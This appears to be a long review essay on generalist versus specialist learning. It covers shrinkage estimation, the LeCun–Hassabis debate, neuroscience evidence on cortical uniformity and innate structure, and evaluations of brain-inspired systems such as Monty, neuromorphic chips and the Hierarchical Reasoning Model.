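In the example below, the four quantities are a parcel's weight, a pond's temperature, a plank's length and a train's speed. Each number is the measurement minus an earlier guess, divided by the instrument's standard error. S is 4 + 1 + 4 + 1 = 10, so the formula multiplies each of these numbers by 1 − 2/10 = 0.8.

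| Quantity | True value | Measurement | Squared error | James-Stein estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.6 | 0.81 |
| Pond | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.09 |
| Plank | −1 | −2 | 1.00 | −1.6 | 0.36 |
| Train | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Total | | | 2.50 | | 1.90 |

The total error falls by about a quarter, but the estimate for the parcel gets worse. With other measurements of the same objects, shrinking could increase the total error, since the theorem guarantees an improvement only on average. The parcel's weight carries no information about the pond's temperature, but the method works because noise tends to make measurements more spread out than the true values, and shrinking them corrects for this.

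El-Mhamdi and colleagues call the paradox a compelling argument for general systems, but they do not distinguish the total error from the individual errors. Someone who cares only about the parcel has no guarantee of a gain, because no way of using the other three measurements can improve on the parcel's own measurement for every possible set of true values. A laboratory that needs one protein predictor is in the same position. A company that sells one model for thousands of uses may care more about the total error.

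The paradox probably explains little of the benefit that AI developers get from varied data. The gain it describes is small when the earlier guesses were poor. With S at 10,000, the formula would shrink the four estimates by only 0.02%. El-Mhamdi and colleagues also cite recommendation systems, which learn what one person likes from the choices of similar people, but these work mainly because people's tastes are related.

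### When a generalist loses nothing

Learning several tasks together can make performance on some of them worse, which is called negative transfer. Goldfeder and colleagues attribute it to tasks that compete for a network's capacity or pull its weights in different directions. A simple example has a single weight, w, and two tasks, with losses (w − 1)² and (w + 1)². A specialist trained on the first task reaches zero loss at w = 1, and a specialist trained on the second reaches it at w = −1. A generalist trained to minimise the sum of the losses ends at w = 0, with a loss of 1 on each task. Training stops there because the two gradients cancel.

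The conflict disappears if the network has a second weight and an input that identifies the task. "Gift" means a present in English and poison in German, so a translator has to compromise only if it cannot tell the languages apart. Negative transfer of this kind comes from a shortage of capacity or information, which more weights and better inputs can fix. Even when a good joint solution exists, conflicting gradients can still slow training, and gradient descent might not find that solution.

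*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) gives an exact condition under which a generalist performs as well as specialists. A task ecology is the mixture of contexts in which a model has to predict the next token, and excess loss is the loss above the minimum that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The theorem states that if a model has no excess loss on an equal mixture of tasks, it has none on any of them, so it matches every specialist at that specialist's own task. This is because the excess loss on the mixture is the average of the excess losses on the separate tasks. None of these can be negative, so their average is zero only if they are all zero.

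The theorem also shows that a specialist can miss distinctions that matter outside its training data. A specialist trained only on English may treat two situations as identical because English text never depends on the difference between them. If some German text depends on that difference, the specialist will have excess loss on that text, and a perfect generalist will have lower loss than the specialist on any mixture that includes it.

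However, "no excess loss" is a very demanding condition. If a model learns 1,000 tasks with an average excess of 0.001, it could have no excess on 999 of them and an excess of 1 on the last, a serious failure. A nearly perfect generalist can therefore be much worse than a specialist at one job. Dalla Riva also proves that some excess is unavoidable if no available model can make all the necessary distinctions. The theorem concerns the best predictions that a model's internal distinctions would allow, and it does not show that ordinary training will reach them.

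Mixture-of-experts models, which Goldfeder and colleagues count as evidence for specialisation, can also satisfy the theorem, because the experts and the part that chooses among them stay fixed after training. On Dalla Riva's account, such a model is still a single generalist.

The guarantee is also limited to data from the training mixture. Dalla Riva trained very small transformers on English, French and German. Their error was higher on Italian and Finnish, and higher still on the Voynich manuscript, which is in an undeciphered script.

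### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, LeCun called general intelligence an illusion, and Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. LeCun later wrote a reply with Goldfeder and colleagues that relies partly on a counting argument that people can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions.

The arithmetic behind the argument that people are specialised is correct. There are 2^100, or about 10^30, black-and-white pictures of 10 by 10 pixels. An arbitrary rule that sorts them into two groups needs one bit for every picture, far more than any brain or computer could store. But this count weights all rules equally, as No Free Lunch does, and almost all of them are patternless lists that nobody wants to learn. The storage limit also applies equally to a person, a chess program and any machine that engineers will ever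 build, so it cannot show that people are specialised in the sense that a chess program is.

Hassabis overstates his case when he says that a general architecture could learn anything computable. The Decoder quotes him as calling brains and AI foundation models "approximate Turing Machines", but a learner has to find a program from data as well as run it. Legg's construction shows that no computable learner can do this for every computable sequence, even with unlimited time, memory and data. Today's transformers also fall short of a universal machine because, as Goldblum and colleagues note, they can process only a limited amount of text at once, though external memory might remove that limit.

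Hassabis can defend human generality with a weaker claim, that people can learn a very wide range of the problems that actually arise. His better evidence is that people invented chess and built jet airliners with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering. No Free Lunch does not contradict this. The theorem implies that a learner must favour some problems over others, as Hassabis accepts, but it does not limit how varied the favoured problems can be.

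LeCun and Hassabis can look at the same facts and disagree because Hassabis is describing what a system could do without limits on time and memory, while LeCun is describing what it can do in practice. LeCun says people are bad at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to explore many branching lines of play. With enough paper, a person could follow a chess engine's instructions by hand and play exactly as well as the engine. But if the engine examines a million positions a second and the person takes a minute over each, the person would need nearly two years to do one second of the engine's work.

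The strongest part of the reply by Goldfeder and colleagues is therefore its point about finite memory, time and attention. They present their argument about finite energy as a restatement of No Free Lunch, but the two are separate. No Free Lunch would hold even for a learner with unlimited energy, because the data give no useful information about new cases when every function is equally likely. Limited energy would still matter in a world full of simple patterns. The energy argument is a good one against universal intelligence as an engineering goal, since a finite machine cannot do well in every computable environment, but Hassabis was not defending that goal.

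Hassabis has the better argument on the point they were disputing, because a system can fall short of universal intelligence without being narrow. Separate specialised systems may still be better for particular jobs because resources are finite. How often they are better depends on how much structure the jobs share and how much computation it takes to exploit that structure. Researchers can find this out only by comparing real systems.

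## What neuroscience shows about built-in and learned structure

The human brain learns a wider range of things than any other system studied so far, and both Hawkins and the evolutionary psychologists use it as evidence. Their claims imply different predictions about what happens when a brain region receives unusual input and what infants can do before they have learned much.

### What each hypothesis predicts

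Cortical uniformity implies that a region that normally handles sound should learn to handle vision when signals from the eyes reach it early enough in life.

In Cosmides and Tooby's version of evolved modularity, the mechanisms are innate. The best-known evidence for it comes from a logic puzzle. Four cards show A, D, 4 and 7, and people choose which to turn over to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. Usually fewer than a quarter choose correctly (A and 7). Cosmides found that about three-quarters succeed when a rule of the same form concerns a privilege that people have to earn. This holds even for unfamiliar rules, such as that a man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. She and Tooby attribute the difference to a mechanism for detecting cheats. They also argue that a general learner could never discover some useful behaviours.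 For example, an animal cannot learn by trial and error to avoid mating with its siblings, because the harm appears only in the next generation.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers defends a looser version in *The Architecture of the Mind* (2006). His modules are distinct processing systems with their own functions, but they may share parts, occupy scattered areas of the brain and learn a good deal. Some may themselves be learned. He thinks people get their flexibility by combining the outputs of many modules, partly through inner speech. Because he says little about where a module should be or how much knowledge it should contain at birth, brain scans are a less direct test of his version than of Cosmides and Tooby's.

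| Observation | Cortical uniformity predicts | Evolved modularity predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A region receives a new kind of input early in life | It learns to process that input | It processes the input poorly, or keeps doing its old job |
| An ability first appears | After relevant experience | With little or no relevant experience |
| Adults have specialised regions | Yes, because regions receive different input | Yes, because regions evolved for different jobs |
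| These regions lie in similar places in everyone | Yes, if the connections between regions are similar | Yes |

The last two rows show why specialised regions in adults cannot settle the question. Reading is the clearest example. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for evolution to have produced a mechanism for it, yet literate adults have a region in the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. According to *A unified model for cross-modal plasticity and skill acquisition*, the same area responds to faces in adults who cannot read. Studies that followed children as they learned to read found that responses to words developed in areas that had earlier responded more strongly to pictures of tools or limbs. Learning can therefore produce a module, in much the same place in different people. The location is probably not arbitrary, since the area seems to have been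 good at analysing combinations of visual features before it processed letters.

### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

The most direct test of cortical uniformity is to change a region's input. Mriganka Sur and his colleagues at MIT did this in newborn ferrets by cutting off the normal input to the auditory thalamus, which relays signals from the ears to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the auditory thalamus, which then sent visual signals along its existing connections to the auditory cortex.

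In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most strongly to edges at a particular angle. Neurons with similar preferences sit together, and the preferred angles change in order around points called pinwheel centres. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, compared four rewired ferrets with three normal ones. Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex were as selective for angle and direction of movement as those in a normal visual cortex. They also formed pinwheels, but the map was less orderly, with about 1.1 pinwheel centres per square millimetre compared with 4.5 in a normal visual cortex. The long-range connections within the cortex had also changed. A tracer injected at one point revealed about 12 patches of connected cells in both the rewired auditory cortex and the normal visual cortex, but only about 4 in a normal auditory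 cortex.

The results suggest that much of the visual cortex's specialisation for vision comes from its input. The untidy map suggests that something about the auditory cortex, or about its unusual input, still limited how orderly the map became.

These recordings could not show what the ferrets experienced. Mind Hacks' *Lightning is always seen, thunder always heard* (2006) describes how von Melchner, Pallas and Sur investigated this. They rewired only one side of the brain and trained the animals to go left for lights seen by the normal side and right for sounds. The ferrets also went left when a light appeared where only the rewired side could detect it, so they treated it as a light. Destroying the normal visual relay on the rewired side made little difference, but destroying the rewired auditory cortex left the animals largely unable to respond to these lights.

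The ferrets could also distinguish coarse stripes from finer ones, although they saw less detail than with the normal pathway. The limits of the auditory cortex may only partly explain this loss of detail, because the rewired cortex received an incomplete version of the usual signal. In *Visual projections routed to the auditory pathway in ferrets*, Roe, Pallas and colleagues (1992) found that only a particular population of retinal cells connected to the auditory thalamus.

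In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), the neuroscientists Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue that people have read too much into such experiments. They count a region as truly reorganised only if it receives a new input, performs a computation it does not perform in a normal brain, and contributes to behaviour by doing so. They grant that the ferrets' auditory cortex received a new input and developed new responses. But an animal can detect a light without using the angle of an edge, so they say the behaviour did not depend on the apparently new computation. The test with stripes required more than detection, but it did not test angles either.

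Makin and Krakauer prefer Sur and his colleagues' explanation that the primary sensory areas perform similar operations on whatever input they receive. They do not know whether visual signals would have had the same effect in the prefrontal cortex, which is built differently. They are objecting to the idea that any region can take on any job, but they accept much of what Hawkins's argument requires, at least for the senses. If vision and hearing already use the same operations, a region can switch between them without changing its algorithm.

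### The visual cortex of blind people

Human evidence comes mostly from people who lost their sight, whose visual cortex becomes active when they read Braille or listen to speech. Some of this activity appears to help them do these tasks. *Resting state functional connectivity in early blind humans* cites cases of people blind from an early age who could no longer read Braille after a stroke in the visual cortex, although they could still feel objects and understand speech. In one experiment, blind Braille readers made twice as many errors when researchers used magnetic stimulation to briefly disrupt activity in their visual cortex.

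A few blind people find their way by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. In *Neural Correlates of Natural Human Echolocation*, Thaler, Arnott and Goodale (2011) scanned two men who do this, one who lost his eyes at 13 months and one who went blind at age 14. The first could tell when a pole had moved by about 3 degrees, even from recordings. In the scanner, both men listened to outdoor recordings of clicks with echoes from a tree, a car or a lamp post, and to matching recordings without the echoes. The echoes increased activity in the visual cortex but made no measurable difference in the auditory cortex. Two sighted men who heard the same recordings showed no difference in activity anywhere in the brain.

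Two people are a very small sample, and a scan cannot show whether the men needed their visual cortex to interpret the echoes. *Neural substrates of spatial processing and navigation in blindness* reports that other small studies have also found activity in the visual cortex of blind echolocators. But echoes carry information about where things are, so the region may have been processing spatial information as it usually does, using signals from the ears.

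Makin and Krakauer give that explanation for most of the evidence from blindness. Outside the primary visual cortex, many "visual" regions already respond to touch or sound in sighted people. They tend to respond to the same kind of thing whichever sense detects it. For example, a region that responds to the sight of bodies responds in blind people to the feel of a model hand. On this view, blindness strengthens connections that everyone has. Makin and Krakauer are also cautious about evidence from magnetic stimulation. Its effects can spread, and it disrupted Braille reading more over the visual cortex than over the part of the cortex that receives touch from the reading hand. They would not expect this difference if the visual cortex only contributed to processing touch.

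Their most striking evidence comes from children blind from birth, some as old as 12, who could see something immediately after surgeons removed their cataracts. They even fell for visual illusions. If the visual cortex had taken on other functions, it should have needed retraining. But some of the children may have had a little vision before surgery, enough to help the normal circuits develop.

Responses to language are harder to explain as the visual cortex applying its usual computation to new input. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Functional reorganization of the visual cortex in blindness*, reply to Makin and Krakauer that the visual cortex of people born blind responds more to grammatically complex sentences and harder arithmetic, and that people with stronger responses did better on tests of grammar. They accept Makin and Krakauer's criteria as a reasonable test of reorganisation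 in the strict sense, and do not claim that anyone has proved a new computation. But they doubt that stronger versions of existing inputs can account for these responses. Makin and Krakauer answer that such tasks involve many processes, so it is hard to know which one the visual cortex is responding to.

*Visual experience shapes functional connectivity between occipital and non-visual networks* compared brain scans of 475 infants with those of blind and sighted adults. In the infants, activity in secondary visual areas rose and fell more closely with activity in the prefrontal cortex, which handles higher thought, than with activity in the areas for hearing and touch. Blind adults had the same pattern, and sighted adults had the opposite one. Some of the difference between blind and sighted adults therefore seems to come from sight changing the brain, which complicates the idea that blindness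 alters a normal starting point. This fits a cortex that learns its role from experience, but the links to the prefrontal cortex were present before the infants had much experience.

### Regions that keep their jobs

Makin and Krakauer also describe cats born deaf, which are better than hearing cats at noticing movement and locating things far out to the side. Researchers temporarily switched off small parts of the cats' cortex by cooling them. Cooling an area that hearing cats use to locate sounds removed the deaf cats' advantage at locating things by sight, but cooling the primary auditory cortex had no effect on their vision. When a visual area was cooled, both deaf and hearing cats failed the visual task, so the auditory regions could not replace it.

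This is compatible with the ferret experiment, in which the primary auditory cortex did become visual, because surgeons had sent the ferrets' visual signals there and nobody had done so for the cats. If the cortex is uniform, a region's job depends on its input, which gives no reason to expect an area to become visual without a strong visual signal.

Studying amputees can show whether a brain region keeps its function after losing its input. In *Stable cortical body maps before and after arm amputation*, Schone, Maimon-Mor and colleagues (2025) scanned three adults before they lost an arm and for between six months and five years afterwards. The participants could still try to move their missing fingers. A program trained on brain activity from before the operation could identify, with 67% to 90% accuracy, which finger they were trying to move, and the neighbouring lip area had not expanded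 into the hand area. This is strong evidence against the older claim that large parts of the adult cortex quickly change function. It is weaker evidence about how the map arose, because a general learning algorithm could also have produced a map that was stable by adulthood. The researchers note that others have found remapping in children.

Most children who have a stroke around the time of birth have lifelong disabilities. This is harder to reconcile with cortical uniformity, because if any region could learn any task, an infant's healthy cortex should compensate well for the damaged part. Language sometimes recovers, and then usually moves to the matching regions of the right hemisphere, which already contribute to language in healthy people. However, strokes often destroy connections as well as cortex, and a healthy region cannot take over a task if the necessary signals no longer reach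 it.

### What is there before learning

The main areas of the neocortex lie in roughly the same places in everyone. Makin and Krakauer note that the map of the body is largely in place at birth. Genes guide this layout, although activity in the developing brain refines it. The areas also differ in their cells and in the thickness of their layers. In 2018 Bosiljka Tasic and colleagues at the Allen Institute compared gene activity in nearly 24,000 cells from a visual and a motor area of the mouse cortex. The two areas shared nearly all their types of inhibitory neurons, which dampen activity, but most types of excitatory neurons occurred in only one area.

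Such differences rule out a cortex made of identical parts but not a shared learning algorithm, since many of the excitatory neurons send signals to different destinations and may need different genes to do so. Each area could also use the same learning rule with different settings, but the claim that there is one algorithm becomes less informative as the number of settings grows.

Faces are a good test of innate knowledge because recognising them mattered to human ancestors and because several brain regions in adults respond to them. *Cortical Face-Selective Responses Emerge Early in Human Infancy* (Kosakowski, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) found such responses in a sample of 65 infants aged about two and a half to nine and a half months. A smaller study, *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, had found no region in six infants that responded more to faces than to objects.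 *The emergence of visual category representations in infants’ brains* used electrical recordings from the scalp and found responses to faces only after four months of age. The larger sample probably explains why the 2024 study found responses that the earlier scans had missed. Yet even its youngest infants had been looking at faces for weeks, so the early responses could still come from fast learning.

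Monkeys raised without seeing faces still prefer to look at them when they first have the chance. But in 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues reported that monkeys raised this way did not develop the usual brain regions for faces, although they did develop regions that responded to hands, which they had seen often. An innate preference may therefore direct an infant's attention to faces, and ordinary learning may then build the region that recognises them. This would require far less built-in knowledge than a complete face-recognition module.

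Newborn animals provide clearer evidence of built-in skill. In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) points out that a colt can walk within hours and a spider hatches ready to hunt. Different species of deer mouse dig burrows of different shapes, and a mouse raised by foster parents of another species still digs the kind of burrow its biological parents dig. Zador explains such skills by natural selection. If one species performs at 98% of its adult level from birth and a competitor starts at 50% and needs a month to catch up, more of the first species will survive to reproduce. Natural selection favours learning when it eventually leads to better performance, or when the environment changes too quickly for evolution to keep up.

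These examples refute the idea that a brain starts as a blank slate, but few of them concern the neocortex. Spiders do not have one, and the spinal cord and older parts of the brain control much of an animal's walking and many of its instinctive reactions. Byrnes assigns innate skills of this kind to his steering subsystem, so they are compatible with a general-purpose learner in the cortex.

### What fits in a genome

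Zador's best-known argument compares the size of the genome with the amount of information in the brain's wiring. Each position in DNA holds one of four letters, which takes two bits to record. The human genome has about 3 billion positions and can therefore hold

3 × 10^9 × 2 = 6 × 10^9 bits,

or about 750 megabytes. Zador assumes that the brain has 10^11 neurons with about 1,000 connections each, which makes 10^14 connections. To specify where one connection leads, a list would have to pick out one neuron from 10^11, which takes about 37 bits. The complete list would need

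10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits,

about 600,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador rounds the gap up to six orders of magnitude, or a millionfold.

The neocortex alone has about 16 billion neurons. With 34 bits per connection and between 1,000 and 10,000 connections per neuron, a list of its connections would be 90,000 to 900,000 times too long for the genome, which also has to encode the rest of the body. Most connections are local, so each could be specified with fewer bits. If every neuron connected only to cells among 10,000 neighbours, each connection would take about 13 bits, but the list would still be at least 35,000 times too long.

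The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* is large enough to specify all of its neural wiring. The worm's 302 neurons have about 7,000 connections, which would take roughly 58,000 bits to list, and its genome can hold about 200 million bits. Worms of the same strain do have largely the same wiring.

The human genome therefore cannot contain a wiring diagram, and Zador concludes that it contains a shorter set of rules for wiring. A short rule, such as connecting every neuron to its four nearest neighbours, can describe a very large network. He thinks evolution has compressed a great deal of useful behaviour into such rules, and that this "genomic bottleneck" favours rules that work in many situations. The similar wiring of the visual and auditory cortex may be a result, he suggests. He therefore accepts something close to the repeated cortical circuit that Hawkins describes, but rejects the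 idea that the brain starts as a blank slate.

Others have used the same numbers to argue that the brain's learning algorithm must be simple. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), the inventor Ray Kurzweil estimated that the genome without its repetitions would take up about 50 million bytes, and that perhaps half of these concerned the brain. On this view, the brain begins with a modest design and gets the rest of its information from experience.

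The arithmetic is consistent with both of these conclusions. Kurzweil's 25 million bytes would be ample for a simple learner, but they would also hold the rules for 2,500 specialised mechanisms if each took 10,000 bytes. The gap also doesn't measure how much a brain has to learn. If a neuron works equally well with any of a thousand neighbours, it can connect to one at random, without the genome or experience specifying which.

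Experiments with artificial networks support Zador's claim that compressed rules can encode skills. In 2024 Sergey Shuvaev, Zador and colleagues described a method in which a small network, standing in for the genome, generates the connection weights of a much larger one. They compressed some standard networks by several orders of magnitude, and the large network could perform nearly as well before any training of its own as a fully trained one. However, they first had to optimise the small network, just as evolution had to find the genome. The experiments also don't show how many of the skills in a human cortex came from inherited rules.

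### What engineers could conclude

If cortical uniformity is true, one learning algorithm can support vision, speech and planning. That would not show that engineers need the cortex's particular algorithm, or whether they should use it to train one broad system or many narrow ones. If Cannell is right that brains and deep networks are the same broad kind of learner, the evidence from rewiring supports deep learning as much as it supports Hawkins's approach.

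If the brain is made of evolved modules, a faithful copy would need many different parts. But natural selection produced those parts by one general procedure, with no built-in information about faces or cheats. Gradient descent might likewise produce specialised parts in a network without engineers designing them. Zador describes animals as the product of two loops, with evolution working over generations and learning within a lifetime. Training an artificial network has to do the work of both, so it is misleading to compare the network's training data only with what a child sees and hears.

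Zador goes further, arguing that what people call general intelligence is so closely tied to human abilities that only a machine built on the same principles as a brain will match it, just as an aeroplane can outfly a bird but cannot swoop silently from a tree to catch a mouse. In 2019 he could say that artificial networks did not come close to a four-year-old in language or reasoning. Language models have since surpassed that standard without any wiring copied from the cortex. His argument is more persuasive for physical skills such as stalking prey, which depend on abilities that evolution refined over hundreds of millions of years.

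Engineers also work under different constraints from evolution. A mammal can pass on less than a gigabyte of genetic information, and its offspring have to learn anything else for themselves. A developer can copy everything a trained model has learned and continue training from there. The balance between built-in and learned structure that suited animals may therefore be a poor guide for machines.

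## How brain-inspired systems have performed

Engineers have copied parts of the brain for decades, and deep learning has benefited. In 1959 and 1962, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described neurons in the cat's visual cortex that respond to an edge at one angle in one small area, and others that respond to the same edge over a wider area. Kunihiko Fukushima built an artificial network in 1980 that alternated layers of these two types. In 1989, Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network with a similar layout to read handwritten postcodes, and convolutional networks descend from that work. The copy was loose, since a convolutional network uses identical weights in different places, and neuroscientists know of no way for a brain to keep the synapses of distant neurons identical.

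Replay copies the brain even more loosely. When a rat sleeps after exploring a maze, neurons in its hippocampus repeat some of their earlier activity. DeepMind's Atari-playing network stored its recent moves and kept training on random samples of them, which its developers called biologically inspired. But Long-Ji Lin had introduced the technique in 1992 to speed up reinforcement learning, and the hippocampus often replays events in order, not at random. Deep learning has therefore taken some useful hints from the brain, and the systems below differ from deep learning in how closely they copy the brain.

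### Hierarchical temporal memory

Numenta's first attempt to turn Hawkins's theory into software was hierarchical temporal memory (HTM), a program that learns sequences. Each input activates a few columns of simulated cells. The program predicts the next input by priming some cells based on earlier inputs, as in Hawkins's account of real neurons. If the prediction is right, only the primed cells in the active columns fire. If it is wrong, every cell in those columns fires, which marks the input as unexpected. The letter B therefore activates different cells after A than after X, so the program can learn that ABC leads to D while XBC leads to Y. It learns continuously by strengthening and weakening individual connections, without backpropagation.

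In 2016 Yuwei Cui, Ahmad and Hawkins used HTM to predict demand for taxis in New York. It was about as accurate as a conventional recurrent network that they retrained regularly, and it adjusted faster when they altered the traffic pattern. The next year Ahmad and colleagues tested programs that look for anomalies in streams of data, such as temperature readings from a failing machine, on a benchmark built by Numenta, which also developed HTM. HTM scored about 70 out of 100, but another detector came within a point of it. Renjie Wu and Eamonn Keogh later argued that this benchmark and several other popular ones contained mislabelled anomalies and anomalies that were trivially easy to detect.

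These are respectable results for one family of tasks, but HTM never became competitive with deep networks on images or language. In the discussion with Burger and colleagues, Ahmad says that the work has taken longer than anyone at Numenta expected, and that the company now wants to make today's AI more efficient. In 2021 he and two colleagues reported that a network with few connections and few active units could recognise spoken words up to 100 times faster on a reconfigurable chip than an ordinary dense network. They trained it by gradient descent, so they were using an idea from neuroscience to improve deep learning rather than replace it.

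### Monty and the household objects

The Thousand Brains Project's Monty, which learns objects by moving a sensor over them, is a closer test of Hawkins's current theory. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (Leadholm, Clay and colleagues, 2025) reported the first measurements. The team taught Monty 77 household objects in a simulator, showing each from 14 angles. It then recognised 98.6% of them at familiar angles and 93.0% at new ones. Adding sensor noise to the new angles lowered accuracy to 88.1%, and also making every surface the same blue lowered it to 73.1%. Guessing would give 1.3%. Monty could still recognise most of the blue objects because it is designed to count mismatches in shape, but not in colour, against a hypothesis.

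Monty needs little data. After one view of each object, it identified the objects correctly about half the time, while a Vision Transformer trained from scratch on the same views reached about 30%. After eight views, Monty reached 88%. A Vision Transformer already trained on 14 million other images recognised the objects about as well as Monty but was much worse at judging which way they were facing. Monty was not especially good at this either, with an average error of 46 degrees after eight views.

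Monty's clearest lead is in learning without forgetting. When the team taught the 77 objects one at a time, Monty lost little of what it had learned, while the pre-trained transformer forgot most of the earlier objects. However, the transformer had none of the usual remedies for forgetting, such as reviewing old examples. Monty starts a new map for each object, so learning a fork doesn't change its map of a mug. But this also means that recognising an object takes more work in proportion to the number of objects Monty knows.

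The project's announcement, *Major Milestone Alert*, said that Monty "outperforms Vision Transformers" and is eight orders of magnitude more efficient. The paper is more cautious, saying that its main purpose is not to argue that Monty is superior. It reports that Monty used about 528 million times less arithmetic in training than the pre-trained transformer. Nearly all of that gap comes from the transformer's pre-training, which took 90 passes through 14 million images, or 1.26 billion image presentations. Adapting it to the household objects took only about 27,000. A developer can download a pre-trained network and do only the adaptation, in which case the ratio falls to roughly 11,000.

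That is still a large advantage, but some of it comes from knowledge that Monty's programmers built in. They wrote the code that turns depth readings into surface directions and curvature, and the code that rotates coordinates. A Vision Transformer has to learn whatever geometry it needs. Sutton would expect this kind of advantage to shrink as computation grows.

It is also unclear how much of the performance depends on the neuroscience. Adding modules that vote, the mechanism that gives the Thousand Brains Theory its name, reduced the number of steps Monty needed to reach a decision but barely changed its accuracy. Letting Monty choose movements that would distinguish between its two leading hypotheses raised accuracy from 95.6% to 96.4%. Most of the performance seems to come from a single module with explicit three-dimensional maps. Leadholm and colleagues acknowledge that Monty's method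 of tracking hypotheses resembles particle filters, which roboticists have long used to locate a robot on a map.

Outside the simulator Monty does worse. Thousand Brains Project's *Benchmark Experiments* gives results for 12 objects photographed with the depth camera of an iPad or iPhone:

| Conditions | Correct |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 73% |
| Bright light | 44% |
| Another object alongside | 44% |
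| A hand covering part of the object | 40% |
| Dim light | 35% |

Each figure is based on only 48 images, and each image shows a single viewpoint, which handicaps a system designed to move. Monty had also learned the objects from 3D scans rather than from the camera.

The 2025 paper did not cover objects that move, objects made of other objects, or actions that change the world. In January 2026, the team was still debating whether to publish on objects made of other objects or spend the time on further development, according to the Thousand Brains Project's *Brainstorming How to Demonstrate Benefits of Compositional Models* (2026). None of these experiments tests Hawkins's claim that the same kind of map also serves for language and mathematics.

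### Spiking networks and neuromorphic chips

A unit in an ordinary neural network passes on a number every time the network runs. A spiking neuron instead adds up its input over time and sends a brief pulse when the total crosses a threshold. Neuromorphic chips are designed for spiking neurons, with memory beside the processing circuits, so that a neuron receiving no pulses uses very little energy.

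Peter Blouw and colleagues made one of the fairer comparisons in 2018. They ran a small network that detects a spoken phrase on several kinds of hardware, using a spiking version on Intel's Loihi chip. Accuracy was about equal. Loihi used 0.27 millijoules per decision, while a graphics processor used about 30, roughly 110 times as much. But a Movidius chip, designed to run conventional networks on small devices, used about 1.5 millijoules, only five to six times as much as Loihi. These figures exclude the power each device draws when idle. The researchers also gave the graphics processor one recording at a time, although such processors are most efficient when they handle many at once.

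Mike Davies and colleagues at Intel surveyed results on the company's Loihi chip in 2021 and wrote that conventional feedforward networks gained little or nothing from it. The large savings, sometimes of several orders of magnitude, came on problems that suit recurrent connections and precisely timed pulses.

The accuracy gap between brain-inspired and conventional networks has nearly closed on some tests. In 2025 Man Yao and colleagues reported that a spiking transformer classified 86.2% of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories. A large conventional Vision Transformer from 2021, pre-trained in a similar way, scored 85.9%. The spiking network sends signals in a brain-inspired way, but it learned by gradient descent, as the Vision Transformer did, rather than by a brain-inspired method.

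Claims that spiking networks save energy often rest on estimates. A common method assumes that a conventional network multiplies and adds at every connection, using about 4.6 picojoules each time, while a pulse in a spiking network needs only an addition, which uses about 0.9. By this estimate, a spiking network saves energy as long as each connection carries fewer than five pulses per image. But this leaves out the energy used to move data around a chip. Zhanglu Yan and colleagues included it in 2024 and found that a typical image network running for six time steps saves energy on most hardware only if more than 93% of its neurons are silent at each step. Each neuron can then send an average of at most about 0.4 pulses per image, less than a tenth of the limit under the simpler estimate.

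Language models are a harder test. SpikingBrain, which Chinese researchers released in 2025, performed nearly as well as comparable open models after training on about 150 billion tokens, but its developers had started from Qwen, a conventional language model already trained on trillions. It begins answering very long inputs up to 100 times faster, mainly because its method of relating distant words takes less computation, and it ran on conventional processors. Steven Abreu and colleagues ran a 370-million-weight language model on Loihi 2, Intel's later chip. In preliminary tests, it was up to three times as fast as a transformer on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. That saving is useful but far smaller than the thousandfold savings that comparisons with the brain suggest.

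The best evidence for neuromorphic chips still comes from small battery-powered devices that have to listen or watch all day. Announcements in the field tend to be about size or money, neither of which measures accuracy or energy use on a task. Intel's Hala Point machine of 2024 has 1.15 billion artificial neurons, and the start-up Unconventional AI raised $475 million in 2025 to build computers as efficient as biology.

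### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, results from a small network appeared to show that imitating the brain could produce better reasoning than far larger language models. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) described a system with 27 million weights, built mainly at the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence. It reported a score of 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which two or three pairs of coloured grids illustrate a rule and the solver gets two attempts to apply it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high scored 34.5%. The new system was trained on only about 1,000 puzzles and no text.

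The design imitates the way higher areas of the cortex work more slowly than lower ones. A fast module handles details and a slow module guides it. If x is the puzzle, and z_L and z_H are lists of numbers holding the current state of the fast and slow modules, then

z_L ← f_L(z_L, z_H, x) at every step,

z_H ← f_H(z_H, z_L) once every T steps.

With T = 2 and two cycles, the fast module updates four times and the slow one twice, and the system reads its answer from z_H. The system uses two speeds because an ordinary recurrent network tends to settle into a stable state, after which further steps change nothing. Here, after the fast module settles, the slow module updates and gives it a new input.

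The system runs this process inside an outer loop. After each pass, it produces an answer, scores whether to stop, and may run the process again from where it left off. During training, the program measures the error and adjusts the weights after every pass. Both modules are small transformers that learn by gradient descent, so the brain-inspired part is their arrangement.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, tested the system on hidden puzzles and took it apart. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* confirmed 32% on ARC-AGI-1, a drop at the high end of what the foundation considers normal between the public and hidden sets. On the harder ARC-AGI-2 the system got 2%, which the foundation did not count as meaningful progress. It then ran ablations on the public puzzles:

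| Change to the system | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| One ordinary transformer of equal size replaces the two modules | Within about 5 points of the original |
| One round of refinement instead of none | Up 13 points |
| Eight rounds instead of none or one | About double the score without refinement |
| Training only on examples from the 400 target puzzles | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

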